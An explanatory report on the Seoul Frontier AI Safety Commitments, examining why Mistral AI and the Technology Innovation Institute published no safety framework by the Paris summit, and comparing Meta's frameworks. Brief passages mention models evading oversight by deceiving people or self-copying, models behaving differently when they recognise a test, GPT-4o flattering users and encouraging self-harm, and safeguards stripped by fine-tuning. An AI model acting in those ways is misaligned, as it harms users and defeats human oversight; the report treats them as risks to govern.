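# Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the safety frameworks they had not published by the Paris summit

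## What the signatories promised at Seoul in May 2024

In May 2024, Mistral AI of France and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) of Abu Dhabi, which both let anyone download their AI models, each promised to publish a plan for handling the most severe risks such models might pose. Neither had done so by the deadline, a summit in Paris that began on 10 February 2025.

The promise was part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary pledges that the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings on AI. Britain had hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and France hosted the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Sixteen organisations signed at Seoul and four more joined before Paris. *Frontier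 AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes Mistral and TII among the signatories without a published plan.

### What a safety framework had to contain

The Seoul text calls the plan a safety framework. In it, a developer sets out how it will assess severe risks from its models, which risks it will not accept, and what it will do about them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, several companies began publishing such documents voluntarily in September 2023, so the signatories had examples to work from. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework.

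AGORA's archived copy of the official text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out the commitments in eight numbered paragraphs. The first four contain most of what a framework needs.

In Paragraph I, signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They were to examine what a model can do, where people will use it, and how well its safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, they were also to consider results from outside testers and their home governments.

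Paragraph II concerns thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the developer adequately reduced it. A signatory had to check whether a model had crossed a threshold and how close it was to crossing one. It also had to explain how it had chosen its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A note to the text lets the developer define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. The only condition is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

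Under paragraph III, the developer explains how it will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing its unreleased weights. Under paragraph IV, it sets out an explicit process for a model that reaches a threshold anyway, and may continue developing or deploying that model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could achieve this. A hypothetical developer might set its threshold at a model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It would test each new model for that ability, add safeguards to any model that had it, test again, and shelve the model if the safeguards failed.

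In the remaining paragraphs, signatories promised to keep improving their methods, assign named roles and enough resources to the work, and tell the public how they were carrying it out.

The commitments do not define a severe risk. The nearest thing to a definition came a day later, when ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. France and the United Arab Emirates, the home governments of Mistral and TII, both joined the statement. It did not bind the companies,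 but any signatory that wanted to write a framework could tell from it roughly which risks governments had in mind.

### Publication and the deadline

The signatories promised to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they had done so in a public document, "a safety framework focused on severe risks", due "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". The text does not specify a calendar date, a length or format, or how strict the thresholds must be, so a short document with weak thresholds could have met its terms. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, put the deadline slightly earlier, "ahead of" the summit, and applied the duty to each company that had not already published. On 7 February 2025, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that signatories were still expected to share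 their efforts before the summit opened the following Monday.

Two clauses gave signatories some discretion. Paragraph VII allows a developer to withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Even then, the developer should share the details with trusted actors such as its home government. The exception covers details of how a developer carries out its commitments, and is hard to read as permission to publish no framework at all.

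The other clause allows the signatories to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future" because the science was moving. They were to be open about any changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". Strictly, this clause too covers how a developer meets the commitments and does not mention dropping the promise to publish. But it is hard to see why a developer that had to explain a change of method to the public would not have to explain producing nothing. Silence past the deadline is hard to reconcile with either clause.

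### Who counted as a frontier developer

A footnote states that references to models or systems in the commitments cover "frontier AI models or systems only". It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that are highly capable, can handle many different kinds of work, and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

Taken literally, the footnote's definition covers a small class, because only a few developers have a model level with the best at any given time. Several signatories, including IBM and Samsung, were not plausibly in that group when they signed. The footnote also has no test for whether a model matches the most advanced ones and no date for the comparison, so a model might qualify in May 2024 and have fallen well behind by the following February.

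The text does not make clear whether a developer without a frontier model had to publish a framework. One reading is that a framework exists to demonstrate responsible handling of frontier models, so a developer that has none has nothing to demonstrate. The other is that all sixteen named organisations promised to publish by the same deadline, with no exception for those further behind. A framework is also largely a plan for models that do not exist yet, and the duty to monitor how close a model is to a threshold is most useful to a developer that has not reached it. The second reading fits better with how the British government presented the deal and with the fact that companies some way from the frontier chose to sign. The first is still arguable, and a developer could have argued for it publicly.

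### Open-weight release

Both Mistral and TII are known for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it produces. In an open-weight model, they are free for anyone to download, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, users send prompts and receive outputs over the internet while the model stays with the company (Fortune, 2025). Developers often call their downloadable models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most are better described as open-weight, because the developer does not release the training data or training process.

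A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of its control over the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because copies already downloaded would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the model.

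Safeguards on downloadable models are also hard to enforce. A company that runs its own model can filter what goes in and out, watch for misuse and close the accounts of people who break its rules. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave the filters out. Safeguards trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests, are a little harder to remove, but a user can undo them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fewer than a hundred examples have been enough to reverse even techniques meant to make models resist this. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users will lack the skill or motive to do this, and that the concern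 is the small number who are highly motivated.

Some measures survive release better. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model may never acquire the knowledge. Casper and colleagues find that this worked well for biological weapons knowledge in some experiments and poorly in others. Open weights also have benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model directly, and hospitals or governments can run it without sending their data to anyone. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, the Chinese developer that signed at Seoul as Zhipu, treat those benefits as the starting point of risk management.

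Open-weight developers made the same promise at Seoul as every other signatory. The text does not address open release as such, and it neither exempts these developers nor places a special duty on them. It mentions weights twice, first where signatories promise to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from theft and again in paragraph III, which also refers to "unreleased" weights. The drafters evidently knew that some signatories release theirs.

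The promise is harder for an open-weight developer to keep in practice. If a company finds that its closed model has crossed a threshold after release, it can withdraw the model or tighten access. An open-weight developer can rely only on its assessment before release to prevent harm, and that assessment has to allow for users who remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that many existing risk protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. They conclude that open-weight developers should set more cautious triggers in their pre-release tests. This suggests that open-weight developers need a different kind of framework, and arguably need one more than closed developers do.

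### No monitor and no penalty

The commitments are voluntary, and the text specifies no body to check whether signatories keep them, no complaints procedure and no consequence for missing the deadline. Paragraph VIII comes closest to providing for outside scrutiny. Under it, developers explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing whether they follow their own frameworks, but outsiders have nothing to assess if a developer has no framework.

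The Next Web (2024) pointed out that the commitments were voluntary and so could not be enforced. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that four major developers had agreed earlier, at Bletchley, to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but that three of them had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to Politico. The magazine asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

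### The signatories

| Home country | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Added by 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

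The UK government added the four later names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. The original text has no clause on joining late and no separate timetable for late signatories, so the newcomers had either three days to publish before the Paris summit or no clear deadline. Mistral and TII had almost nine months. METR later counted twelve of the twenty signatories with a published framework.

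### Statements at the signing

The host governments presented the commitments as promises to act. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the commitments would ensure that the world's leading AI companies "provide transparency and accountability on their plans to develop safe AI". Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, said he expected companies to put effective safety measures in place from design through to use. At the close of the summit, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that the companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models".

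In a statement for the British announcement, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said that trustworthiness and safety had to stay at the core of the technology's development, and that her institute was "committed to open source its large language models". She did not mention a framework or explain how the institute would reconcile open release with the promise to hold back a model that was too dangerous. *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024) reported her remarks in the Emirati press, along with the pledge to publish frameworks before the French summit. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, did mention his company's framework and said he looked forward to discussing it in France, but METR also lists Inflection among the signatories that had not published one.

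The UK government's announcement quoted representatives of thirteen of the sixteen signatories, but none from Mistral, Naver or Samsung.

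## What Mistral said about severe risk and open release before the deadline

Mistral seems never to have publicly explained, in English or French, why it published no safety framework. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, talked a good deal about severe risk and open models between 2023 and early 2025. His views could explain the omission, but he does not appear to have given them as the reason, so any link is an inference.

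### What Mistral released, and how

Mensch, who came from Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. According to Mistral AI's own history, the company released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023. Anyone could download it, as well as Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model released that December.

Mistral did not release all its models openly. It introduced its first commercial models in December 2023 and added Mistral Large, then its strongest, on 26 February 2024. Early that year, Mensch told the investor Elad Gil in an interview, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that the strategy was to offer very strong open models alongside closed ones that were "much stronger". Some paying customers also received the weights of the commercial models and could modify them. When Mistral released Mistral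 Large 2 in July 2024, anyone could download the weights for research, but commercial users needed a paid licence. On 30 January 2025, eleven days before the Paris summit, the company released Mistral Small 3 with open weights and few conditions.

In May 2024 TIME asked Mensch why his most capable models had moved behind an API, a paid connection to a model on someone else's servers. He said this had always been the plan, because open models bring in developers, some of whom later pay for faster or better-managed versions. His reasons were commercial, and he did not mention safety.

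Mistral's first release, Mistral 7B, had no built-in moderation. It would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Meta's Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to do. 404 Media reported that it was inconsistent, explaining how to attack a woman in the street but refusing a user who asked about beating his wife and suggesting he see a therapist. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), Mensch said of the missing moderation, "It was not a mistake." He thought the safest approach was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what it may and may not answer. a16z, a venture capital firm that invested in Mistral, listed "less restrictive filtering" among the attractions of the company's models.

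### Mensch's case

Mensch told Gil that Mistral had felt forced to speak up in October 2023 because of a big movement against open-source AI. He thought people were conflating several debates. One was about existential risk, which he called ill defined and lacking in scientific evidence. Another was about national security and the fear that language models could help people make biological weapons, and he thought evidence was lacking there too. He wanted attention on more ordinary problems, such as how a company controls its deployed model's output and deals with bias.

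He told Gil that imitated voices and deepfakes were "very concerning" and that Mistral had avoided these harms by keeping to text. But he argued that generating text never enables very harmful behaviour. Even with misinformation, he said, the hard part is spreading it rather than writing it.

Mensch was blunter about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at most tasks. He told the New York Times that such talk was "about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in it, according to *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025), first published in April 2024.

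Much of his argument depends on a comparison with programming languages. People can write malware or useful software in the same language, and nobody holds the language responsible. He told the Sifted audience that a model is the same kind of tool, so whoever builds an application on it is responsible for safety. But he added that companies like his should give developers the tools to put guardrails on models. In *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024), a podcast recorded in December 2023, he called a language model "just a mathematical tool" and saw no point in regulating something neutral.

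Mensch also claimed that openness makes models safer. He told TIME that open source was the only way people had found to govern software collectively, and that it had already worked for cybersecurity and operating systems. "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," he said. "I only see benefits."

Hogg also reported that Mensch wanted light regulation in Europe and did not think it safe to let American competitors set the ground rules. This reflects a common worry that heavy rules favor large incumbents, which can more easily afford to comply. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, had warned that the EU's AI Act could "kill" the company. Mensch had argued during the debate over the Act that lawmakers should regulate uses instead of models, but in May 2024 he told TIME that the Act was workable, since Mistral already documented how it evaluated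 its models.

In that interview, which took place the month Mistral signed at Seoul, TIME asked Mensch whether he could imagine a model with capabilities that would make him keep it behind an API or not deploy it at all. He replied, "Not in the foreseeable future." His reason was that Mistral's models had predictable capabilities.

This does not directly contradict the Seoul promise, since a company can agree to hold back a dangerous model while believing that it will not build one soon. But signatories had also promised to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. TIME asked Mensch for something close to such an example, and he gave none. To publish a framework, Mistral would have had to describe a case that its chief executive said he could not foresee. That may be part of why it did not publish one, though the company has not said so.

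### Whether his views justify having no framework

A developer that doubts a risk can write that doubt into its safety framework. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes how developers can test how much a model would help a malicious actor carry out a predefined scenario, and then set thresholds based on the amount of help. A company that expects its model to give no help can adopt the threshold, run the test and publish the result. If Mensch was right, Mistral's models would have passed and the company could have released them as planned, but it would have wanted to know before release if he was wrong.

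A framework of this kind does not have to be elaborate, either. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, and it starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. Mensch believed his models had predictable capabilities, which should have made writing a framework easier still, since a developer that can predict what its next model will do can also say which results would be unexpected.

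His complaint that existential risk is ill defined is stronger. The Seoul text did not define severe risk, so a small company might reasonably have wondered what it had to test for. But it was free to choose its own thresholds, and if it found the wider debate muddled, it could have limited itself to weapons and cyberattacks, where scenarios are easier to specify.

Mensch's claim about text was already dated when he made it. In the same conversation with Gil, he described function calling, which lets a model operate other software and so do more than generate text. He said that getting such agents to work and evaluating them would be one of the biggest challenges ahead. By 2026 he was telling a French commission of inquiry that modern models could orchestrate cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan*.

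The comparison with programming languages assumes that models don't give unskilled people new abilities, which is the point in dispute. Writing malware in C takes skill that the language doesn't supply. The worry is that advanced models might supply it, and the way to find out is to measure whether they do. The comparison also works badly for the people who matter most here, those who intend harm. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on Mistral 7B has every reason to add filters, but someone who downloads the model to do harm is their own application maker and will add none. Mensch told TIME, as a selling point, that Mistral deployed its technology in places "where we stop having control". This also means that Mistral's last chance to prevent misuse is when it decides whether to release a model.

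Most of the extra scrutiny that openness brings comes after release. That works for an open-source operating system, because most users are glad to install a fix. But people who want a model's help with a nerve agent will keep the old copy, so public scrutiny cannot replace the pre-deployment assessment that Mistral promised at Seoul.

Open release does not fully explain why Mistral had not published a framework, because its best models were often not open. Outsiders could not download Mistral Large when it launched, so they could not examine it in the way Mensch recommended. Mistral was selling the model through Microsoft's cloud and, like any other closed developer, could have monitored its use and withdrawn it. Whatever made a framework awkward for Mistral 7B therefore did not apply to Mistral Large.

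The worry about incumbents doesn't apply well to a voluntary promise, because each signatory wrote its own framework and no American rival could have set Mistral's thresholds. Cost is a fairer objection. Safety testing takes staff and computing time, and Mensch told TIME that the company had spent a little over €25 million in twelve months, a fraction of what its competitors were spending. But Mistral announced in June 2024, eight months before the deadline, that it had raised $645 million, which was enough to pay for a short document and some inexpensive tests.

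### Meta's framework

A developer could defend open release and still publish a framework, as Meta did. Meta was the best-known American developer of open-weight models, and Mistral had aimed to beat Meta's Llama models with its first release. Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit, and explicitly tied it to the Seoul commitments.

Several passages in Meta's framework resemble Mensch's arguments. Meta argued that sharing weights lets the wider community assess a model independently and improves the science of testing, and said it intended to keep releasing models openly. It noted that experts disagreed widely about how AI would develop, and that the catastrophes in the document did not reflect what its current models could do. It also limited itself to risks that met four criteria, roughly those a sceptic would use to keep speculative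 dangers out of a framework: the outcome had to have a plausible causal path, and the harm had to be catastrophic, impossible to bring about in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy.

Meta then worked backwards from six outcomes it wanted to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it described one or more threat scenarios and the abilities a model would need. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skills learns enough to carry out complex chemical or biological work. To help them, a model would need, among other things, graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to summarise technical material for a non-expert.

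Staff test an early version of a model for these abilities and continue training if it lacks them. If it has them, they test further and may run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with a control group who do not. Meta then assigns the model one of three levels. At "moderate", Meta may release it. At "high", where the model gives significant help towards a scenario without enabling it outright, Meta does not release it unless mitigations bring the risk down. At "critical", where the scenario would not happen without this particular model and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, Meta stops development.

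Meta addressed open release mainly through its tests. It distinguished models used only internally or in its own products, models shared with a few trusted partners, and models released in full. It promised to design its evaluations around the planned kind of release and to consider how a threat actor might enhance the model with other tools. So the same model could be acceptable inside a Meta product and too dangerous to put online for download. Mensch had said in May 2024 that he could not foresee such a case.

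Meta's document was undemanding. It set no numerical thresholds, because Meta considered the science of evaluation too immature, and it left the final judgement to senior managers. Some of the mitigations it listed, such as filtering misuse and blocking certain regions, do little once people have the weights. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed the concession that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticised Meta for covering only deliberate misuse and ignoring what AI agents might do by themselves. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, listed Meta and Mistral among the ten of the original sixteen signatories that had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Still, critics could find these faults because Meta had published the document.

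### What Meta has changed since

On 8 April 2026 Meta announced a replacement in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) and described it as significantly more rigorous. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more rigorous in some respects. It adds loss of control to the risks it covers, including the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and it commits Meta to publishing a risk report for each new frontier model it releases. However, the instructions attached to the three levels are less strict.

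| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |
| High | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |

The difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because the 2025 version already let a "high" model move down a level once Meta had reduced the risk. Meta also made the "high" level easier to reach in one respect, since a model now qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whereas in 2025 a model counted as critical only if it was essential to enabling one. But Meta removed the plain instruction to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind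 as companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers still gave Meta a C- for its safety framework and Mistral an F.

The new rules on open weights are stricter and more specific. Before releasing weights, Meta now promises to train the model further on dangerous subjects to find the most a determined user could get out of it. It must also assume that adversaries can retrain the model, whereas for a closed model it assumes they can only send prompts. In the cybersecurity tests, Meta first gives a model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it does better than that in any category, Meta treats it as "high" and holds back the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. A model intended for open release must also go through these tests after fine-tuning.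 If Meta later opens a model that it first released in closed form, it must update the published risk report.

Meta's release practice has changed too. The section on transparency no longer includes the sentence about intending to continue open releases. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Muse Spark, the first of a new line of models, had been extensively evaluated under the updated framework. Meta (2026) judged the remaining risk acceptable for release in its own assistant, Meta AI. The company was still opening smaller models in August (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). In September it would not say whether it would open the weights of a newer version of Muse Spark (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In October it introduced its most capable models, with access through an API (Meta, *Muse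 Wonder*, 2026).

This is close to the arrangement Mensch described in 2024, of releasing good models openly and selling better ones. There is little basis for crediting the framework with the change, since Meta also had commercial reasons for it. But the company could change its approach to open release and explain in a public document how it would test each kind of model.

### The best reply on Mistral's side

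Mistral could answer that a framework would have changed nothing. Under Meta's 2025 rules, a model reached the critical level only if a scenario would not happen without it, and the uplift studies compared the model with what people could already do using textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A developer whose models did no more than those already available would always pass. If Mistral was far enough behind the frontier to be in that position, it could have adopted Meta's framework unchanged and still released all the same models. Defenders of Mistral 7B made a cruder version of this argument when they said that the model only repeated what was already on the internet.

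It is a good argument for a short framework. Mistral could have written that its models trailed the best available ones, that it would check this before each release, and that it would test more thoroughly once the gap closed. Mensch expected the gap to close. He told TIME that Mistral intended "to compete on the frontier" and to keep catching up. One weakness of the argument is that if every developer measures its model against those already released, each can add a little capability and none is responsible for the total. Meta partly addressed this in the 2026 version of its framework by asking whether an outcome would be possible with existing tools other than general-purpose AI.

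Mistral could also point to outside testing. Yoo (2025) reported in January that the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were jointly assessing models from Google and Mistral. Many developers with safety frameworks had not arranged this kind of scrutiny. But the institutes were looking for weaknesses related to language and culture, not testing whether the models would help with weapons, and anyone can test a downloadable model without its developer's involvement.

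Meta published a promise to stop and softened it fourteen months later, so it arguably gave the public less than it seemed to. Mistral made the same promise at Seoul, where it undertook not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within its thresholds, but it never put that promise in a framework of its own. Readers can compare Meta's two versions and see what the company gave up. Mistral never said where its thresholds were, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept to them.

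## The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body that gave no public account

Mensch argued about severe risk in public, but TII has apparently never explained why it had no safety framework. It has published papers, licences and press releases about its Falcon models, but little about severe risk that would suggest a reason.

### Part of the Abu Dhabi government

TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC). According to the council's profile for the STS forum, an international science conference, the Abu Dhabi government established ATRC, which sets the emirate's priorities in advanced technology. In ATRC's *Our Structure*, TII is the applied research arm, and a sister body, ASPIRE, funds and manages research programmes. A third arm, VentureOne, brings the results to market. When the council announced VentureOne in January 2022, its tasks included making money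 from the intellectual property of TII's research centres (*Advanced Technology Research Council Announces New Commercialization Arm*, 2022).

TII's budget does not seem to be public. According to a profile by the Abu Dhabi Space Debate, a conference, the council is responsible for pooling funds and for driving policy and regulation. So TII answers to a body that helps shape the rules it works under. Mistral, by contrast, raised its money from investors, announced the sums and had to find paying customers. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, described a national mission in Al Etihad's *From lab to market* (2025), saying that her institute and its sister bodies were helping the UAE build technologies instead of adopting them.

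It is unclear who decides whether to release a Falcon model. Faisal Al Bannai, the council's secretary-general and an adviser to the UAE president, spoke publicly about the release of Falcon 40B in Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute launches open source Falcon 40B AI model for research*, and about the release of Falcon 3 in December 2024. This suggests that the releases mattered to people above TII, but he may have been announcing others' decisions.

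The Seoul text allows confidential sharing with a home government, so TII, as a state body, could have given the council its safety plans without any public record. There is no evidence that it did, and it would still have had to publish a framework.

### Falcon releases before the summit

TII first announced Falcon on 15 March 2023 as a "proprietary" model with 40 billion parameters, or weights, and presented it as an advance in the UAE's "sovereign capabilities in AI" (*Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon LLM*, 2023). In May it issued a licence that required commercial users to pay royalties (TII, 2023). On 31 May it dropped the royalties and moved the model to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. It attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" (*UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty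 Free*, 2023).

Falcon 180B, the largest of the series, followed in September 2023. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) called it one of the three best language models in the world, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. They also noted that the definition of "frontier models" kept shifting, and counted GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as early examples. So TII's researchers knew the term six months before the institute signed at Seoul, and ranked their own best model close to those models.

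After that, TII built smaller models. In the same month as the Seoul summit, it released Falcon 2, an 11-billion-parameter model designed to run on a single graphics card. The largest Falcon 3 model has 10 billion parameters, and TII advertised that the family could run on laptops.

| Date | Model | Terms | Safety material |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 40B | Apache 2.0, after a brief period with royalties | Toxicity check on the training data; advice to deployers |
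| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | TII licence with an acceptable-use policy; hosting needs permission | Same paper as Falcon 40B |
| May 2024 | Falcon 2 11B | TII licence with an acceptable-use policy | No safety section in the technical report |
| August 2024 | Falcon Mamba 7B | TII licence with an acceptable-use policy | No safety tests among the reported results |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3, 1B to 10B | TII licence with an acceptable-use policy | The announcement mentions only the policy |

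The 2023 paper contains the most on safety. Almazrouei and colleagues strongly recommended that anyone deploying a Falcon model first add guardrails and test for bias and harm in the intended use. They classed production use without an adequate risk assessment as outside the model's intended uses. TII itself checked the toxicity of the training data and found it in line with other common datasets. The researchers noted that this check measured only rude or disrespectful content and missed social bias and harmfulness. They left most of the work on alignment to later research.

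The later reports contain less. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of Falcon 2 on language, mathematics, code and images. The closest to a safety test was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The only other reference to safety is a sentence noting that the licence includes a policy promoting responsible use. *Falcon Mamba* (2024), published five months after the signing, has a nearly identical sentence and a similar set of tests.

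One of those tests, GPQA, would have been useful in a framework. It consists of very hard, graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Meta's framework lists graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry among the abilities a model would need to help with a weapon. On the public leaderboard that TII used, where 0 is the score for guessing and 100 is perfect, Falcon Mamba scored about 8 and Falcon 2 about 3. A multiple-choice test cannot establish that a model is safe, but a developer of small models could have started with this kind of easily gathered preliminary evidence, and TII had already published it for another purpose.

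### What the licences required of users

From Falcon 180B onwards, TII attached an *Acceptable Use Policy* to the main Falcon releases. Under its four prohibitions, users agree not to break the law, exploit or harm minors or other living beings, spread verifiably false information in order to harm people, or defame or harass anyone. The policy does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, though the first two prohibitions would cover most uses of either. After signing at Seoul, TII issued versions for new models in August and December 2024 with the same four prohibitions.

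The licences, collected in TII's *Terms and Conditions* (2024), require anyone who passes on a Falcon model or a modified version to impose the same restrictions on the next user. TII can update the policy and users must follow the latest version, so TII could in principle add a ban on weapons work that would apply to copies already downloaded. But the licences have no procedure for reporting or investigating misuse, and the copyright permission they grant is perpetual and irrevocable, subject to the terms. TII supplies the models "as is" and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate.

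Falcon 180B's licence gave TII more control than the others. Anyone who wanted to offer the model to third parties through an API had to apply to TII for a separate licence. TII could have used this requirement to vet the companies that would give most people access, but the licence stated no safety criteria and the purpose may well have been commercial. Users could still run the model themselves or build it into a finished product without asking. TII left the requirement out of the licences for Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba.

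Terms like these are common, but outsiders can rarely tell whether developers enforce them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers. All ten published rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. Enforcement is harder when the model can be downloaded.

A safety framework places duties on the developer instead. Suppose a future Falcon model could give a novice real help in making a nerve agent. A user who asked for that help would break the licence, but only the Seoul commitments called on TII to test for the ability and, if necessary, withhold the model. A licence could be one of the safeguards in a framework, but it does little to stop someone who already intends to commit a crime.

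### Silence after the signing

When TII signed the Seoul commitments, Aaraj called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI, Stickings reported. A general web search finds no later page from TII or the UAE government that mentions the commitments, but it could easily have missed a statement in Arabic or one deep in a government website.

On 17 December 2024, eight weeks before the Paris summit, TII announced its new models in *Falcon 3* (2024). The release quotes Al Bannai, Aaraj and the chief researcher of TII's AI centre on access, efficiency and scientific excellence. It mentions the acceptable-use policy but not the commitments, a framework or any safety testing.

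Outsiders cannot tell from TII's silence why it had not published a framework. It may have decided that the promise did not apply to small models, started a framework and missed the deadline, or given the matter no further thought.

### G42, which did publish

G42, an AI and cloud computing company also based in Abu Dhabi, made the same promise on the same day and published a framework by the summit. In its summary of the framework, G42 names two outside collaborators, METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

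According to G42's press release, the framework sets capability thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making. If a model approaches one, the company will add safeguards, change the system's behaviour or limit deployment. G42 also promised internal audits, a yearly external review and a public transparency report. These are the company's own descriptions, and the promised audits are of little use until someone carries them out. But G42 addressed the main commitments in the Seoul text, and METR lists the document among published frameworks.

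Both developers are based in the UAE, so a general UAE policy against publishing cannot explain why TII did not publish a framework. Several differences between the two developers might explain it, but the link between each difference and the missing framework is an inference.

Stickings reported that Microsoft, also a signatory, had invested $1.5 billion in G42 the month before Seoul. Microsoft may have wanted its partner to have a framework, or G42 may have wanted to look dependable to American investors, but neither company appears to have said so. TII, as an arm of a government council, had no outside shareholder to reassure.

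Access to American chips is a weaker explanation. It rests on an inference about G42's motives, that the company needed to satisfy officials in Washington, who control exports of the most advanced chips, and thought a safety framework would help. It also doesn't clearly distinguish G42 from TII, which depended on American hardware too. Almazrouei and colleagues trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in the cloud of Amazon, another signatory. The explanation would be stronger if G42 needed many more chips than TII did, or more advanced ones.

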